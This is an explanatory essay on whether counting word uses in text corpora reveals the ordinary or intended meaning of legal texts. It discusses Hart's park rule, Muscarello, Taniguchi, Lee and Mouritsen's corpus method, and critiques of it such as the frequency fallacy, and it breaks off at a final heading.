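# Does frequency in language data reveal what people mean by an instruction?

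## What is the ordinary meaning of an instruction, and why count words to find it?

The ordinary meaning of a text is what its words would convey to ordinary speakers of the language. When people dispute the wording of a statute, a contract or a will, American judges usually look first for its ordinary meaning, and often look no further. Since about 2010, some judges and scholars have tried to find it by searching large collections of text for the disputed word and counting how often people use it in each sense. Critics answer that a common use of a word need not be its ordinary meaning, let alone what the writer had in mind.

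The standard example in this dispute is the rule "no vehicles in the park". It bans cars, but does it also ban bicycles, ambulances on a call, or aeroplanes?

The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart introduced the rule against vehicles in the park in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart was answering the American "legal realists", who he thought overestimated how uncertain the law is because they spent so much time on hard appeals. Hart held that a general word has a core of settled applications and a surrounding "penumbra" of debatable ones. For "vehicle", the core includes cars, and his doubtful cases were bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles and aeroplanes. Later writers added many more, including the ambulance, stroller and wheelchair listed in *No Vehicles in the Park* (Schlag, 1999).

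"Vehicle" has several senses, including an agent of transmission, as when a dog is the vehicle of an infection, and a conveyance for people or goods. A word's sense is different from the set of things the word applies to. Two people can agree that the park rule is about conveyances and still disagree about whether a pair of roller skates is one.

A word is ambiguous when two or more of its senses remain possible in the context. "Carries a firearm", for instance, can mean bearing a gun on the body or transporting it. A word is vague when it has one sense with unclear limits, as with the roller skates. The bicycle may be a doubtful instance of "conveyance", which is vagueness, or the reader may have to choose between the senses "any conveyance" and "motor vehicle", which is ambiguity. Counting can show which of two senses people use more often, but it is much less obvious how it would find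 the limits of a single sense.

People who draft park rules seem unwilling to rely on the word "vehicle" alone. The City of Boston's *Parks rules and regulations* forbid "any vehicle except a wheelchair, baby carriage or other like vehicle", and a separate clause forbids bicycles, scooters, roller skates and skateboards. The exception is needed only if a baby carriage might otherwise count as a vehicle, and the separate clause only if a bicycle might not. Since a bicycle is surely closer to a car than a baby carriage is, the drafters probably expected different readers to interpret the word differently.

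The ambulance raises no such puzzle, because everyone agrees that it is a vehicle. The doubt is whether the people who made the rule wanted to keep it out. That is a question about intended meaning, or what the person who gives an instruction wants to convey by it. (Boston's ban has an exception for anything done "under the auspices of public authority", which presumably lets the ambulance in.)

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, used a similar case to reply to Hart in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958). He imagined local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. He thought nobody could say whether the rule covers the truck without asking what the rule is for. He argued that even the easy cases are easy only because we already know roughly what the rule is for. A noisy car, for example, must stay out whether the aim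 is quiet or pedestrian safety.

Fuller added a second example, a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. One man dozes off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has brought a blanket and pillow and settled down for the night, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Under the literal wording, only the first man broke the law. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the second man and freed the first would be unfaithful to the law.

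Schauer replies that the truck is a problem for the rule only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words therefore convey something by shared convention before anyone asks what a particular rule is for. This seems right, and Fuller's examples depend on it, because a rule's words can clash with its purpose only if they already mean something. Ordinary meaning and intended meaning are therefore different, though they usually agree.

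### Why courts look for ordinary meaning

Schauer thinks Hart almost certainly took his aeroplane example from an earlier Supreme Court case, *McBoyle v. United States*. A trial court had sentenced McBoyle to three years in prison for moving a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The 1919 statute covered cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". Holmes (1931) accepted that one can use "vehicle" for something that flies, but in everyday speech the word "calls up the picture of a thing moving on land", and the Court reversed the conviction. Holmes wrote that the law should give fair warning "in language that the common world will understand". He refused to extend the statute on the guess that Congress would have chosen broader words if it had thought of aircraft.

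Holmes had defended the same approach long before he applied it to McBoyle. In *The Theory of Legal Interpretation* (1899), he considered a man who gives away "my gold watch" but owns more than one. Holmes supposed that a court would not hear evidence about which watch the man privately had in mind, but would hear about circumstances showing which watch a normal speaker of English would have meant by the same words. Ordinary meaning in this version takes account of the situation but not the speaker's private intention.

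The reasons for the approach include fair notice and predictability. People can plan around a text, and officials can apply it consistently, if it means what most readers take it to mean. Courts also cite respect for the lawmaker, since the legislature enacted the words. Mouritsen, in *Ordinary meaning in common law legal interpretation*, adds that judges hope to keep their own reactions to a case out of the decision, and that voters can hold the legislature accountable if its words lead to an unpopular result.

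Fair notice and respect for the lawmaker can favor different readings of a law, because the first depends on how the public understands the words and the second on what legislators meant by them. One reading can satisfy both only so far as legislators write the way the public reads. Courts face a similar problem with wills. According to Tobia's *Testing Ordinary Meaning* (2020), the intention of the person who made the will is supposed to control, yet most courts refuse to hear outside evidence of it once they find the wording plain. They treat ordinary meaning as the best evidence of intended meaning, and sometimes as the only evidence they will accept.

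### Four things that courts call "ordinary"

Judges agree far more about the value of ordinary meaning than about what it is. Lee and Mouritsen, in *Judging Ordinary Meaning* (2018), made the best-known case for settling the matter with data; Thomas Lee was then a justice of the Utah Supreme Court. They found that judges use the phrase for at least four points on a scale of frequency, and they illustrated the scale with the park rule:

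- A possible use is one that speakers have made at some time. "Vehicle" for a carrier of infection is possible, so on this test the rule could ban dogs.
- A common use is one that speakers make regularly. "Vehicle" for any conveyance is common, and it would take in the bicycle.
- The most common use is the one that outnumbers the others in a given setting. Lee and Mouritsen suppose that in a park this might be "motor vehicle", and then the bicycle may enter.
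- The only use, or very nearly the only one, is what judges tend to have in mind when they call a meaning "plain".

Lee and Mouritsen also describe a fifth notion of ordinary meaning, the prototype, which is not strictly about frequency. A prototype is the most typical member of a category, as a car is of vehicles. Holmes's "picture of a thing moving on land" sounds more like a prototype than a word count.

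The choice among these can decide a case. In *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), the Supreme Court had to decide whether a man "carries a firearm" when he drives to a drug deal with a gun locked in his glove compartment. All nine justices said they were applying the ordinary meaning of the phrase, and they split five to four. Justice Breyer, for the majority, looked at how newspapers and magazines write about carrying guns and reported that "perhaps more than one-third" of the examples involved carrying in a vehicle. He took that as support for treating the use as ordinary. Justice Ginsburg, in dissent, pointed out that the other meaning turned up about two-thirds of the time. They used the same rough count but disagreed about what it had to show for a meaning to be ordinary. As Lee and Mouritsen show, neither justice was consistent. Breyer elsewhere called transport the "primary" sense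 of "carry", and Ginsburg elsewhere defended her own reading merely as an accepted one.

The question in *Taniguchi v. Kan Pacific Saipan* (2012) was whether someone who translates documents is an "interpreter", whose fee the losing side in a lawsuit must pay. The majority chose the more common use, a person who translates speech. The three dissenters thought a less common but acceptable use should count as well, a disagreement that more data about English would not have ended.

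### What is wrong with dictionaries and intuition

Before anyone proposed counting words, judges who wanted evidence of ordinary meaning mostly used dictionaries. A dictionary can show that a sense exists, but it gives little evidence of which sense is ordinary. *Webster's Third New International Dictionary*, a favourite of American courts, expressly disclaims any "enduring hierarchy of importance" among the senses it lists. The *Oxford English Dictionary* lists the oldest sense first, yet Breyer stressed in *Muscarello* that its first definition of "carry" was about conveyance by cart, wagon, ship or horse, and that bearing a weapon came twenty-sixth.

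Mouritsen illustrates this with the noun "car". The Oxford entry first lists a wheeled and usually horse-drawn conveyance, then the passenger compartment of a balloon, then a railway carriage. The motor car comes fourth, with the note "Now the usual sense". A judge who took the first sense as the ordinary one would conclude that a law on the import of cars applies to carts rather than motor cars.

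Some dictionaries claim to put frequent senses first, and the *Random House Dictionary* states this as a general policy. Lee and Mouritsen doubt that such claims are reliable, because the editors of the older unabridged dictionaries worked from quotations that readers had happened to notice, and readers notice unusual uses more readily than ordinary ones. A judge can also look for a definition that supports a preferred reading, since there are many dictionaries, each with several definitions of a common word, and courts have no accepted rule for choosing among them.

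The other tool is the judge's own intuition about what words mean. It works well enough in easy cases, since nobody needs evidence that a baby sling is not a vehicle. But Tobia notes that a judge may be unable to tell an easy case from a hard one, because both can feel equally clear. Psychologists call the underlying error false consensus bias, the tendency to overestimate how many other people share one's view. Mouritsen cites work by Lawrence Solan, Terri Rosenblatt and Daniel Osherson (2008), who found the bias in people's readings of contracts and warned that a judge may think the meaning of a text is plain when only a minority of people read it that way. Intuition is especially unreliable for common words, because they tend to have the most senses.

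Old texts make the problem worse. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution guarantees a jury in civil suits over more than "twenty dollars". "Dollar" there almost certainly meant the Spanish silver coin, but a modern reader naturally thinks of banknotes.

### Why counting looked better

Lee and Mouritsen argue that the ordinary meaning of a word is the sense a speaker most likely has in mind when using it in a given context. On their account, finding that sense is a factual question that we can answer with facts about language use, and judges who rely on dictionaries or their own intuition fail to treat it as one.

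One judge had already tried to collect such facts with Google. In *United States v. Costello* (2012), Richard Posner, an appeals judge in Chicago, had to decide whether a woman was "harboring" her boyfriend, an immigrant without legal status, by letting him live in her flat. Posner compared the number of search results for phrases such as "harboring fugitives" and "harboring guests", found more for "harboring fugitives", and concluded that the verb suggests hiding someone from the authorities. Lee and Mouritsen liked the idea but criticised how Posner carried it out. He gave no reason for picking those phrases. Google ranks pages by a secret method, its results vary by place and day, and it counts pages rather than uses of a phrase. Posner also could not restrict the search to English written in 1917, when Congress passed the original law.

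A corpus (plural corpora) avoids most of these faults. It is a searchable collection of naturally occurring text or speech, usually chosen to represent a particular speech community, meaning a group of people who share conventions of language use. The Corpus of Historical American English, for example, goes back to 1810 and holds between 10 and 20 million words for most decades, so a court interpreting a statute from the 1960s can search English from that decade. Searches range from simple counts to lists of the words that usually appear near a given word. They attracted lawyers because they are public, so other people can check them in a way they can't check a judge's intuition. If a judge reports that a word has one sense in nine examples out of ten, the losing side can run the same search, read the same examples and say where the judge misread them.

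Repeating a search checks only the count, however, and a lawyer who relies on the count still has to make two inferences. The lawyer first infers ordinary meaning from frequency, reasoning that ordinary readers would take the park rule to cover only cars and trucks because people mostly write "vehicle" about those. The lawyer then infers intended meaning from ordinary meaning, reasoning that the council meant to let bicycles in because ordinary readers would take the rule that way. Either inference can be wrong even when the count is accurate.

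## How is a corpus used to choose between two readings?

The count comes before either inference, and the U.S. Supreme Court case *Muscarello v. U.S.* (1998) shows how much judgment counting takes. Federal law adds five years in prison for a person who "uses or carries a firearm" during a drug trafficking crime. Frank Muscarello, who had a gun in his glove compartment, admitted during plea proceedings that he had "carried" it for protection, but argued that the statutory word did not cover a gun kept there. The majority opinion also covers the case of two men who put a bag of guns in the trunk of a car and drove to a drug sale, where they planned to rob the sellers.

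All three men lost. Stevens, O'Connor, Kennedy and Thomas joined Breyer in the majority, and Rehnquist, Scalia and Souter joined Ginsburg in dissent, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's official summary. Scalia and Thomas, probably the two justices most committed to deciding cases by ordinary meaning, took opposite sides.

Breyer relied on literature as well as dictionaries. In the King James Bible, servants carry a man in a chariot, and Robinson Crusoe carries things away in his boat. These examples don't involve guns, so Breyer also searched the *New York Times* and a second news database for sentences containing forms of "carry", "vehicle" and "weapon" together. He found thousands and based his estimate of perhaps more than a third on a random sample of them.

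Including the word "vehicle" in the search favored the majority's reading from the start, because a sentence that mentions a vehicle is much more likely than other sentences to be about carrying something in one. Breyer called the search crude, and he ran it to make sure that English has no special rule against "carrying" a gun in a car. A few genuine examples are enough to show that no such rule exists, but his fraction doesn't measure how common this use is among all sentences about carrying guns.

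Ginsburg retorted that the other meaning accounted for about two-thirds of the sentences, but that figure was what remained after Breyer's one-third, which came from a slanted sample. Breyer had not reported what the remaining sentences were about, and a sentence can contain all three words without fitting either reading (an army truck that carries missiles, for instance).

### From the corpus to the count

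Lee and Mouritsen took up the same question twenty years later with a more careful procedure, which starts with choosing a corpus. They mainly used American sources from the News on the Web corpus, which then held 5.2 billion words from online newspapers and magazines since 2010. For older usage, they used the Corpus of Historical American English. Both choices involve a judgment about whose English matters. They thought edited American prose was a reasonable match for a written law addressed to the whole country, although the statute dates from the 1960s and most of their evidence from the 2010s. Software had already labelled each word in these corpora with its part of speech, so a single search for the verb "carry" also finds "carries", "carrying" and "carried".

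The second step is to list collocates, the words that appear near "carry" more often than chance would predict. A common way to rank them, and one that these corpora offer, is the mutual information score:

$$\text{MI} = \log_2 \frac{\text{times the two words appear together}}{\text{times they would appear together by chance}}$$

A score of 3 means that two words occur together eight times as often as they would by chance. The top fifty collocates of "carry" included "concealed", "gun" and "permit", but also "yards", "touchdowns", "penalty", "virus" and "mosquitoes". The list gives an idea of the range of uses, from footballers carrying the ball to felonies carrying sentences and mosquitoes carrying disease. But it can't settle the case, because "gun" is just as likely to appear near "carry" whether the gun is in a holster or a glove compartment.

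The next step is to match the grammar of the statute. As Ginsburg had pointed out, the dispute was about "carries a firearm", not "carries" in general. In the statute a person carries a weapon, so Lee and Mouritsen looked for examples with the same structure by searching for "carry" within a few words of "firearm". This excluded the results about footballers and mosquitoes. Narrowing a search this way does not always work so well. When they searched for "vehicle" near "park", about 40 percent of the results were about vehicles *in park*, as opposed to reverse or drive.

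The search for "firearm" had a different problem. Most of the lines it produced referred to the statute at issue in *Muscarello* or to similar ones. Counting those lines would be circular, because they repeat the disputed phrase without showing what anyone means by it. Lee and Mouritsen therefore added "gun", "pistol", "handgun" and "rifle", which are more common in everyday writing. This was sensible, but it could affect the result. Rifles don't fit in holsters as pistols do, so a sample with more rifles might well contain more guns in trucks.

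The corpus then displays concordance lines, each showing one occurrence of the word with some text on either side. A user can ask for a random sample of 100 to 1,000 lines. If a line is too short to understand, the user can click through to a longer passage.

Someone then has to code each line, which means reading it and assigning it to a sense. Lee and Mouritsen looked for physical clues. A suspect in body armor who is "carrying two handguns" as he runs for the back door has them on his person, and so do people whose handguns are in shoulder or belt holsters. They also assigned to this sense a line about a crowd in which "those carrying guns" checked their ammunition at the door. That seems right, but they had to infer where the guns were. Lee and Mouritsen did the coding themselves and give no figure for how often a second reader would have agreed with them.

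### What 104 out of 271 means

Lee and Mouritsen read 271 lines. The gun was on the person in 104 of them and in a car in five. The remaining 162 were either unclear or irrelevant, and they don't report how many were of each kind. They concluded that carrying on the person is "overwhelmingly the most common use".

These figures give very different percentages depending on which lines are counted. Carrying on the person makes up 95 percent of the 109 lines they could decide, but only 38 percent of all the lines they read. Carrying in a car makes up 5 percent of the decided lines and 2 percent of all the lines.

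Neither denominator is obviously right, because the 162 lines include clear, unclear and irrelevant ones. The irrelevant lines should be excluded because they are not evidence for either side. Excluding the unclear lines is harmless only if they would divide between the senses in about the same way as the clear ones, and they may not. A reporter may be more likely to say where a gun was when it was somewhere unusual, in which case guns carried on the person would make up an even larger share of the unclear lines than of the clear ones. On the other hand, a sentence about "a permit to carry a gun" may be unclear because the writer meant to cover both a gun in a holster and one in a glove compartment. Such a line would favor Breyer, because it suggests that "carry" has one broad sense that includes both.

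The discarded unclear lines probably don't change which sense is more common. At least 100 of the 162 would have to be about carrying a gun in a car for that sense to outnumber carrying one on the person, and few newspaper readers would expect that. The figure of 95 percent is much less secure, which matters if the test of ordinary meaning is whether a use is common. Only 5 of the clear cases are about carrying a gun in a car, so that use looks rare. But if even a third of the discarded lines were about cars, the total would be 59, and it would be hard to call the use uncommon.

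Lee and Mouritsen gave more detail about the verb "harbor", from the case in which Posner had used Google. They read about 140 lines on harboring fugitives, terrorists, criminals, aliens and refugees. They coded 32 as giving shelter, 23 as concealing and three as unrelated, and could not decide 83. The lines they could decide leaned slightly away from Posner's conclusion that the word suggests hiding someone. But the separate count of undecided lines shows that most of the evidence is indecisive, and they said it was hard to tell the ordinary meaning from it. The decided lines for "carry" are far more lopsided, which is a good reason to draw a firmer conclusion there, but without a separate count of the unclear lines, a reader can't tell how firm it should be.

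The historical corpus gave the same ranking from much less evidence. It produced 28 lines for "carry" with the various words for guns, of which 18 were about carrying on the person and two about carrying in a car. Carrying on the person therefore made up 90 percent of the 20 decided lines and 64 percent of all 28. If the 20 decided lines were a random sample, the true share of car-carrying could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 percent. The top of that range is close to the "one-third" that Breyer considered ordinary. The corpus that best fits the date of a law may thus be too small to provide much evidence about what the law means.

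### An interpreter who never translates a document

The count was more one-sided for "interpreter", the disputed word in *Taniguchi*. A Japanese baseball player had sued a resort over an injury and lost, and the resort wanted him to pay what it had spent on translating documents for its defense.

Lee and Mouritsen found that the collocates of "interpreter" in recent news included "speaking", "sign", "deaf" and "through", the last because public figures often speak *through an interpreter*. The collocates of "translator", such as "poet", "editor" and "bible", had more to do with publishing. They then read 188 concordance lines for "interpreter". Some were about performers of music or readers of the Constitution, many were about people who translate speech, and none were about people who turn a written text in one language into a written text in another.

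The nearest case in the sample was from Moscow in 1992, where an interpreter for the American ambassador translated a Russian transcript from a cockpit voice recorder aloud into English for a group of visitors. Ginsburg had argued in her *Taniguchi* dissent that the line between written and oral translation is doubtful, partly because interpreters sometimes translate written documents aloud.

Finding no written uses in 188 lines is strong evidence that the written use is uncommon in American news, but it doesn't show that the use is absent. If the lines were a random sample, a use that made up as much as 1.6 percent of the total could still have been missed by chance. Lee and Mouritsen went further and wondered whether the written sense was even possible. That seems too strong, since *Webster's Third* defines an interpreter as "one that translates" and then adds that the word applies especially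 to people who translate orally.

The dates are again a weakness. Congress passed the Court Interpreters Act in the 1970s, and the historical corpus has so few examples of "interpreter" from that decade that the word's two main collocates were "an" and "through".

### The case for counting

A corpus count depends on many choices, but Lee and Mouritsen argue that it improves on what judges already do, which is estimate from memory how people use words. A judge who calls a meaning "ordinary" without looking anything up relies only on their own sense of the language, and knows which result each answer would produce. Lee and Mouritsen compare using a corpus to doing the same sum with a calculator instead of in one's head.

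This is a strong argument, and the criticisms above support it. We can object to Breyer's search because he wrote down his three search words. Lee and Mouritsen published enough figures for us to calculate that 104 is 38 percent of 271, and to notice and object to their 162 unexplained lines. An opponent can rerun a search with rifles excluded, or recode the unclear lines, and see whether the answer changes.

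Repeating a search exactly is hard. Lee and Mouritsen had criticised Google because its results vary from day to day, but the news corpus also grows every night, and each search returns a new random sample. They recommend copying the lines into a spreadsheet. A court that attached such a spreadsheet, with a code beside each line, would answer most of the complaints about "carry".

Mouritsen has argued that a judge may go to the corpus looking for support for one reading, but that a contrary meaning becomes difficult to ignore after a few hundred lines of examples.

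A count can also favor neither reading, as it did for "harbor". That result is still useful in American criminal cases, where the rule of lenity gives the defendant the benefit of the doubt when a statute is ambiguous. Judges often disagree about whether a statute is ambiguous enough for the rule to apply, and they usually decide on impression. A corpus that shows two senses in regular use gives them firmer evidence.

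For old texts, a corpus may be the only option, because we can't survey the readers of 1810 about what "carry" meant to them, as we can with living people.

Lee and Mouritsen claim less for the method than critics sometimes suppose. They treat the most frequent sense only as a presumption that other evidence can overturn. They would use a corpus as a last resort, after the statute's structure and context have failed to settle the question, and only for disputes about the senses of a word. It would not help, for example, with a dispute over whether a phrase at the end of a list applies to every item or just the last one.

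### Which courts have used it

The method entered American case law through Lee's own court in Utah. In 2011, in a separate opinion in an adoption case, he used corpus data to interpret the word "custody" in a federal law on parental kidnapping. He used it again in *State v. Rasabout* (2015) to interpret the phrase "discharge a firearm", and this time a majority of his colleagues objected.

The Utah majority objected that judges lack training in linguistics, that they should not look for evidence neither side has presented, and that cases would become slower and more expensive if each side had to hire an expert. On the second point, Lee and Mouritsen discuss a case in which Posner bought the safety clothing worn at a poultry plant and filmed court staff changing in and out of it, to see how much of a lunch break this took. A colleague protested that an appeals court should not run experiments.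 Lee and Mouritsen reply that Posner was investigating what had happened to the parties, whereas a judge who searches a corpus is investigating what the law means, which is a judge's job and something judges already consult dictionaries to do without asking permission.

The distinction seems sound, but if the judge runs the search alone, the parties still don't see the coding until they read the decision, when it is too late to argue about it. This appears to have happened fairly often. *A Practical Primer on Law and Corpus Linguistics*, from the *Utah Bar Journal*, counted eleven judicial opinions that mentioned the method, but only eight cases in which the lawyers had used it in their briefs. Lee and Mouritsen agree that the analysis is better when both sides can test it.

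In *People v. Harris* (2016), the Michigan Supreme Court considered a state law that limited the use of "information" a police officer had given under threat of losing his or her job. The justices disagreed about what counted as information. The majority and the dissent both searched a corpus and reached opposite conclusions, which Ramer took as a reason to question the method's usefulness. He also described the decision as the first majority opinion to rely on the method, although Lee and Mouritsen list a 2013 Utah decision in which the court gave corpus data in a footnote on the phrase "out of the state". Much as in *Muscarello*, the justices shared data but disagreed about what to infer from it.

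By 2020, the supreme courts of Idaho and Minnesota had joined those of Utah and Michigan in using corpora, as Ebert reported in *Corpus Linguistics* (2020). In 2018, a federal trial court in Washington ran its own search of historical English to interpret "rural district" in a dispute about credit unions. Tobia's count of opinions that used corpus linguistics, reported in The Verge Today's *Legal corpus linguistics mask mandate judges*, found one in 2011, five more up to 2017, and 24 between 2017 and 2020. Most of the judges were Republican appointees.

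The best-known use came in April 2022, when Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, struck down the national mask mandate for travellers. The case depended partly on the meaning of "sanitation" in a public health statute. According to *Corpus Linguistics in the Court* (2022), by the law firm Bradley, she searched the Corpus of Historical American English for the word and read the results in context.

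The US Supreme Court has been more hesitant. Lee and Mouritsen mention an influential brief based on corpus data in *FCC v. AT&T* (2011), but the Court has encountered the subject mainly over the Second Amendment right to "bear arms". In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the majority held that "bear" meant "carry", and it defined "carry" by quoting Ginsburg's dissent in *Muscarello* (1998), which had limited the word to having the weapon on the person. Scholars later searched collections of early American English for the phrase "bear arms". Their findings came up as a challenge to *Heller* in *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), according to BYU's *Legal Opinions*, a list of cases that involve corpora, but the challenge did not persuade the majority.

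In 2024 the US Supreme Court overturned *Chevron*, a doctrine under which judges had accepted a government agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges now have to resolve the ambiguity themselves, and *Traditional and Computational Canons* points out that claims about plain meaning matter more as a result. Even so, corpus searches remain optional in American courts as of 2026, and a judge who runs one has no settled standard for how many lines to read or what to do with the unclear ones. Lee and Mouritsen expected in 2018 that lawyers and linguists would work out such standards in time. Roemling's *Statutory Interpretation and Corpus Evidence* (2025) still treats frequency, context and the representativeness of corpora as unsettled, and examines a case in which the court's interpretation was in tension with the corpus evidence.

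## Why can the commonest use of a word be the wrong reading?

Even if courts agreed on how many lines to read and what to do with the unclear ones, they would still have to infer ordinary meaning from frequency. The inference goes roughly like this:

1. In a suitable corpus, people use the disputed word in one sense much more often than in the other.
2. Ordinary readers take a word in the sense in which people use it most often.
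3. Ordinary readers would therefore take the word in this law in its more frequent sense.

Critics use the term "frequency fallacy" for inferring what a word means from its most common use. They can accept the count but reject the inference, because people may use a word mostly in one sense for reasons that have little to do with how they understand it.

Herenstein (2017), in *The Faulty Frequency Hypothesis*, shows how this could have happened in *State v. Rasabout*, the Utah case about the word "discharge". Andy Rasabout had fired twelve shots at a house, and the court had to decide whether he had unlawfully discharged a firearm once or twelve times. Justice Lee found 86 uses of the verb near words for guns. He read 43 as referring to a single shot and one as referring to several, and found 36 inconclusive. He concluded that the single shot was "overwhelmingly the ordinary sense". His colleagues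 reached the same result without a corpus, and all twelve convictions stood.

But perhaps people who fire a gun usually fire it once. Newspapers would then have more single shots to report, and the count would favor single shots whatever "discharge" meant. Lee's coding shows how easily facts about guns can affect the count. He treated accidental discharges, which apparently made up 16 of his 43 lines, as single shots because an accidental pull of the trigger is very unlikely to empty a magazine. That fact about guns doesn't tell us whether a writer would describe twelve deliberate shots as one discharge or as twelve.

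### Three reasons a use can be frequent

How often a word turns up in the news for some kind of event depends on how often the event happens, how much people write about it each time, and how often they choose this word for it:

$$\text{uses} = \text{events} \times \text{articles per event} \times \text{share of articles with the word}$$

Only the last factor bears directly on meaning. Herenstein calls the other two the prevalence and the newsworthiness of the thing itself.

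Suppose that 1,000 pipes burst in a year and newspapers print one article for every ten of them, while 10 great storms get 100 articles each. If reporters use the word "flood" in 70 percent of both kinds of article, it appears in 70 articles about pipes and 700 about storms. Storms account for 91 percent of the total, although reporters find the word equally suitable for both. Pipes burst a hundred times as often as storms strike, but each storm gets a thousand times as much coverage as each burst pipe. The difference in the totals therefore comes from reporting bias, which is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them.

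A word can even be used more often for events that it fits less well. Suppose there were 100 articles about burst pipes and 1,000 about storms. If reporters called every burst pipe a flood, but used the word in only 20 percent of the storm articles because they preferred "hurricane", there would be 100 uses about pipes and 200 about storms.

A larger sample doesn't help with this. Herenstein discusses law professor Randy Barnett's survey of what "commerce" meant when the US Constitution gave Congress the power to regulate it. Some scholars think it covered the production of goods for sale as well as trade and transport. Barnett examined all 1,594 uses of the word in the *Pennsylvania Gazette* from 1728 to 1800 and found only three that hinted at anything broader than trade and transport. He reasoned that if people had readily understood a broader meaning, it would have appeared in such a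 newspaper. Herenstein suggests that the exchange of goods may have been more newsworthy than their manufacture. Having 1,594 uses makes us very confident that the *Gazette* mostly used "commerce" for trade, but it doesn't help us explain why.

### Hessick's flood and the replies to it

The law professor Carissa Byrne Hessick made the objection with an imaginary law that gives relief to flood victims. A water main bursts and leaves three inches of water in a neighbour's basement, and someone has to decide whether the neighbour is a flood victim. A corpus search might show that 70 percent of the uses of "flood" are about disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, because those get far more coverage. Hessick argues that we can't tell from this figure whether an average American would call the water in the basement a flood.

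In *The Corpus and the Critics*, their 2021 reply to their opponents, Lee and Mouritsen quote this example and respond to it in several ways. They first argue that the frequency fallacy is a straw man. Lee had written in a 2011 opinion that courts should not "blindly" give every word its most frequent meaning. Before that, Mouritsen had called such a rule arbitrary because Congress sometimes uses the less frequent of two senses.

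Lee and Mouritsen did say these things, but in 2018 they still presumed that the ordinary sense of a term is the one that occurs most often in a properly controlled context. Even a presumption needs some reason to treat frequency as a guide to meaning, and the controls don't provide one. We could limit the search for "flood" to American newspapers from the right decade and to sentences built like the one in the law, and 91 percent of the results could still involve storms.

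Lee and Mouritsen next reply that news affects people as well as corpora. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how likely an event is when examples come easily to mind, a bias called the availability heuristic. Lee and Mouritsen argue that after weeks of reports about a hurricane, the average American's idea of a flood may have changed too. This is possible, but they offer no evidence that news changes the meanings of words this way. Someone who pictures New Orleans on hearing "flood" may still come home to a wet basement and say that it has flooded. The reply is also hard to reconcile with their claim that a corpus is a check on the excessive influence of recent events. If heavy coverage changes the ordinary meaning of "flood", its influence isn't excessive. Otherwise, a corpus full of hurricane reports misleads the judge in the way Hessick describes.

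They answer that a judge can compare different periods and kinds of text to see whether big floods are overrepresented in newspapers. This would help detect the problem. Suppose a corpus of repair records had one entry for each burst pipe and one for each storm, and "flood" appeared in 70 percent of both. Storms would then make up 1 percent of the uses of "flood" instead of 91 percent. A judge who saw such a large difference should realize that at least one of the counts depends on what the writers had occasion to discuss. But the judge still wouldn't know which count to believe, and here neither one reflects what "flood" means.

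Lee and Mouritsen support the comparison across periods by citing Tony McEnery, Helen Baker and Carmen Dayrell, who used corpora to identify droughts in nineteenth-century Britain. This example seems to help the critics more, because researchers can find droughts in old texts only because people write about droughts when they happen. Changes in a word's frequency can therefore reflect the weather.

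The evidence about basements is a better answer. Lee and Mouritsen found 234 usable lines in a corpus of online news in which "flood" appeared within five words of "basement". Some of those basements may have flooded in hurricanes, and the figure doesn't show how deep the water was. Still, it is good evidence that people readily use "flood" for water in a house, which would help Hessick's homeowner. It supports the homeowner's reading because the use exists and seems normal, whatever share of all uses of "flood" it makes up. Breyer's newspaper search supported his reading in much the same way.

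Finally, they object that Hessick's example is about vagueness, whereas they recommend corpora for choosing between two senses of an ambiguous word. A big flood and a little flood are both floods, and the dispute is over how little water is enough to count as one. They are right about the example, but their reply defends the method only where the disputed uses are two different senses. It is far from clear that this is true of the cases they chose to demonstrate the method.

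### One sense or two?

Carrying a gun in a holster and carrying one in a glove compartment could be two senses of "carry". They could also be a common and a less common instance of one sense, as a parakeet and a dodo are both instances of "bird". Dodos rarely come up in modern writing, but no sense of "bird" includes parakeets and leaves out dodos. (To exclude something because a corpus has no examples of it at all is a related mistake, the nonappearance fallacy.)

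Frequency is much better evidence of meaning when a word has two senses than when it has only one. "Vehicle", for example, can mean a conveyance or a carrier of infection. If we know nothing else about the sentence, the more frequent sense is the better guess, whatever the reason it is more frequent. But that guess is for a sentence drawn at random from the corpus, and the odds may be different in a hospital's hygiene rules or a criminal statute. When a word has only one sense, the reader doesn't have to choose, and a rule about birds applies to rare birds as much as to common ones.

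Lee and Mouritsen call this the "closely related senses" problem, and they concede more on it than on any other point. They describe it as serious and unresolved, and they accept that "carry" and "interpreter" can each be read either way. In 2018 they already suspected that people who translate speech and people who translate documents were examples of the same kind of interpreter.

They add that everyone who interprets a law has this problem, including the justices in *Muscarello*, who assumed that they were choosing between two senses. That is true, but counting can make the problem harder to see. Coders need categories before they can count, and once they have sorted the lines into "on the person" and "in a car", the categories look like competing senses. But the coders have only recorded where each gun was. A line about a man with a pistol in his belt doesn't show that the writer would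 have chosen a different verb if the pistol had been in his car.

In their 2018 article, Lee and Mouritsen suggest a way to use the count even if "carry" has one broad sense. If nearly everyone who writes about carrying a gun means carrying it on the body, readers probably think of that first. Lee and Mouritsen call this the "top-of-mind" sense. The broader "reflective" sense includes whatever people would accept if pressed. On their view, courts have to choose between the two, and the choice depends on why ordinary meaning matters. A court concerned with fair notice might use the top-of-mind sense so that nobody is surprised. A court that wants to carry out the lawmakers' presumed intention might prefer the reflective sense.

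The most frequent use of a word may not be the first that comes to mind. *What we talk about when we talk about corpus frequency* cites a 2008 study by the linguist Gilquin, who noted that linguists often assume the two are the same without saying so. She found that the two measures give different results and can't be treated as signs of the same thing. A judge who wants to know what readers think of first may therefore have to ask them.

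The other problem is that people can have fair notice of something that doesn't come to mind first. A visitor who reads "no dogs" might picture a labrador, but can hardly complain of surprise that the rule covers a chihuahua. Notice depends on whether a moment's thought would make the application clear, which is closer to the reflective sense. Holmes's aeroplane case is a more convincing example of unfair surprise, because many readers would doubt even on reflection that a law about cars, trucks and motorcycles covered aircraft.

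### What else would the writer have called it?

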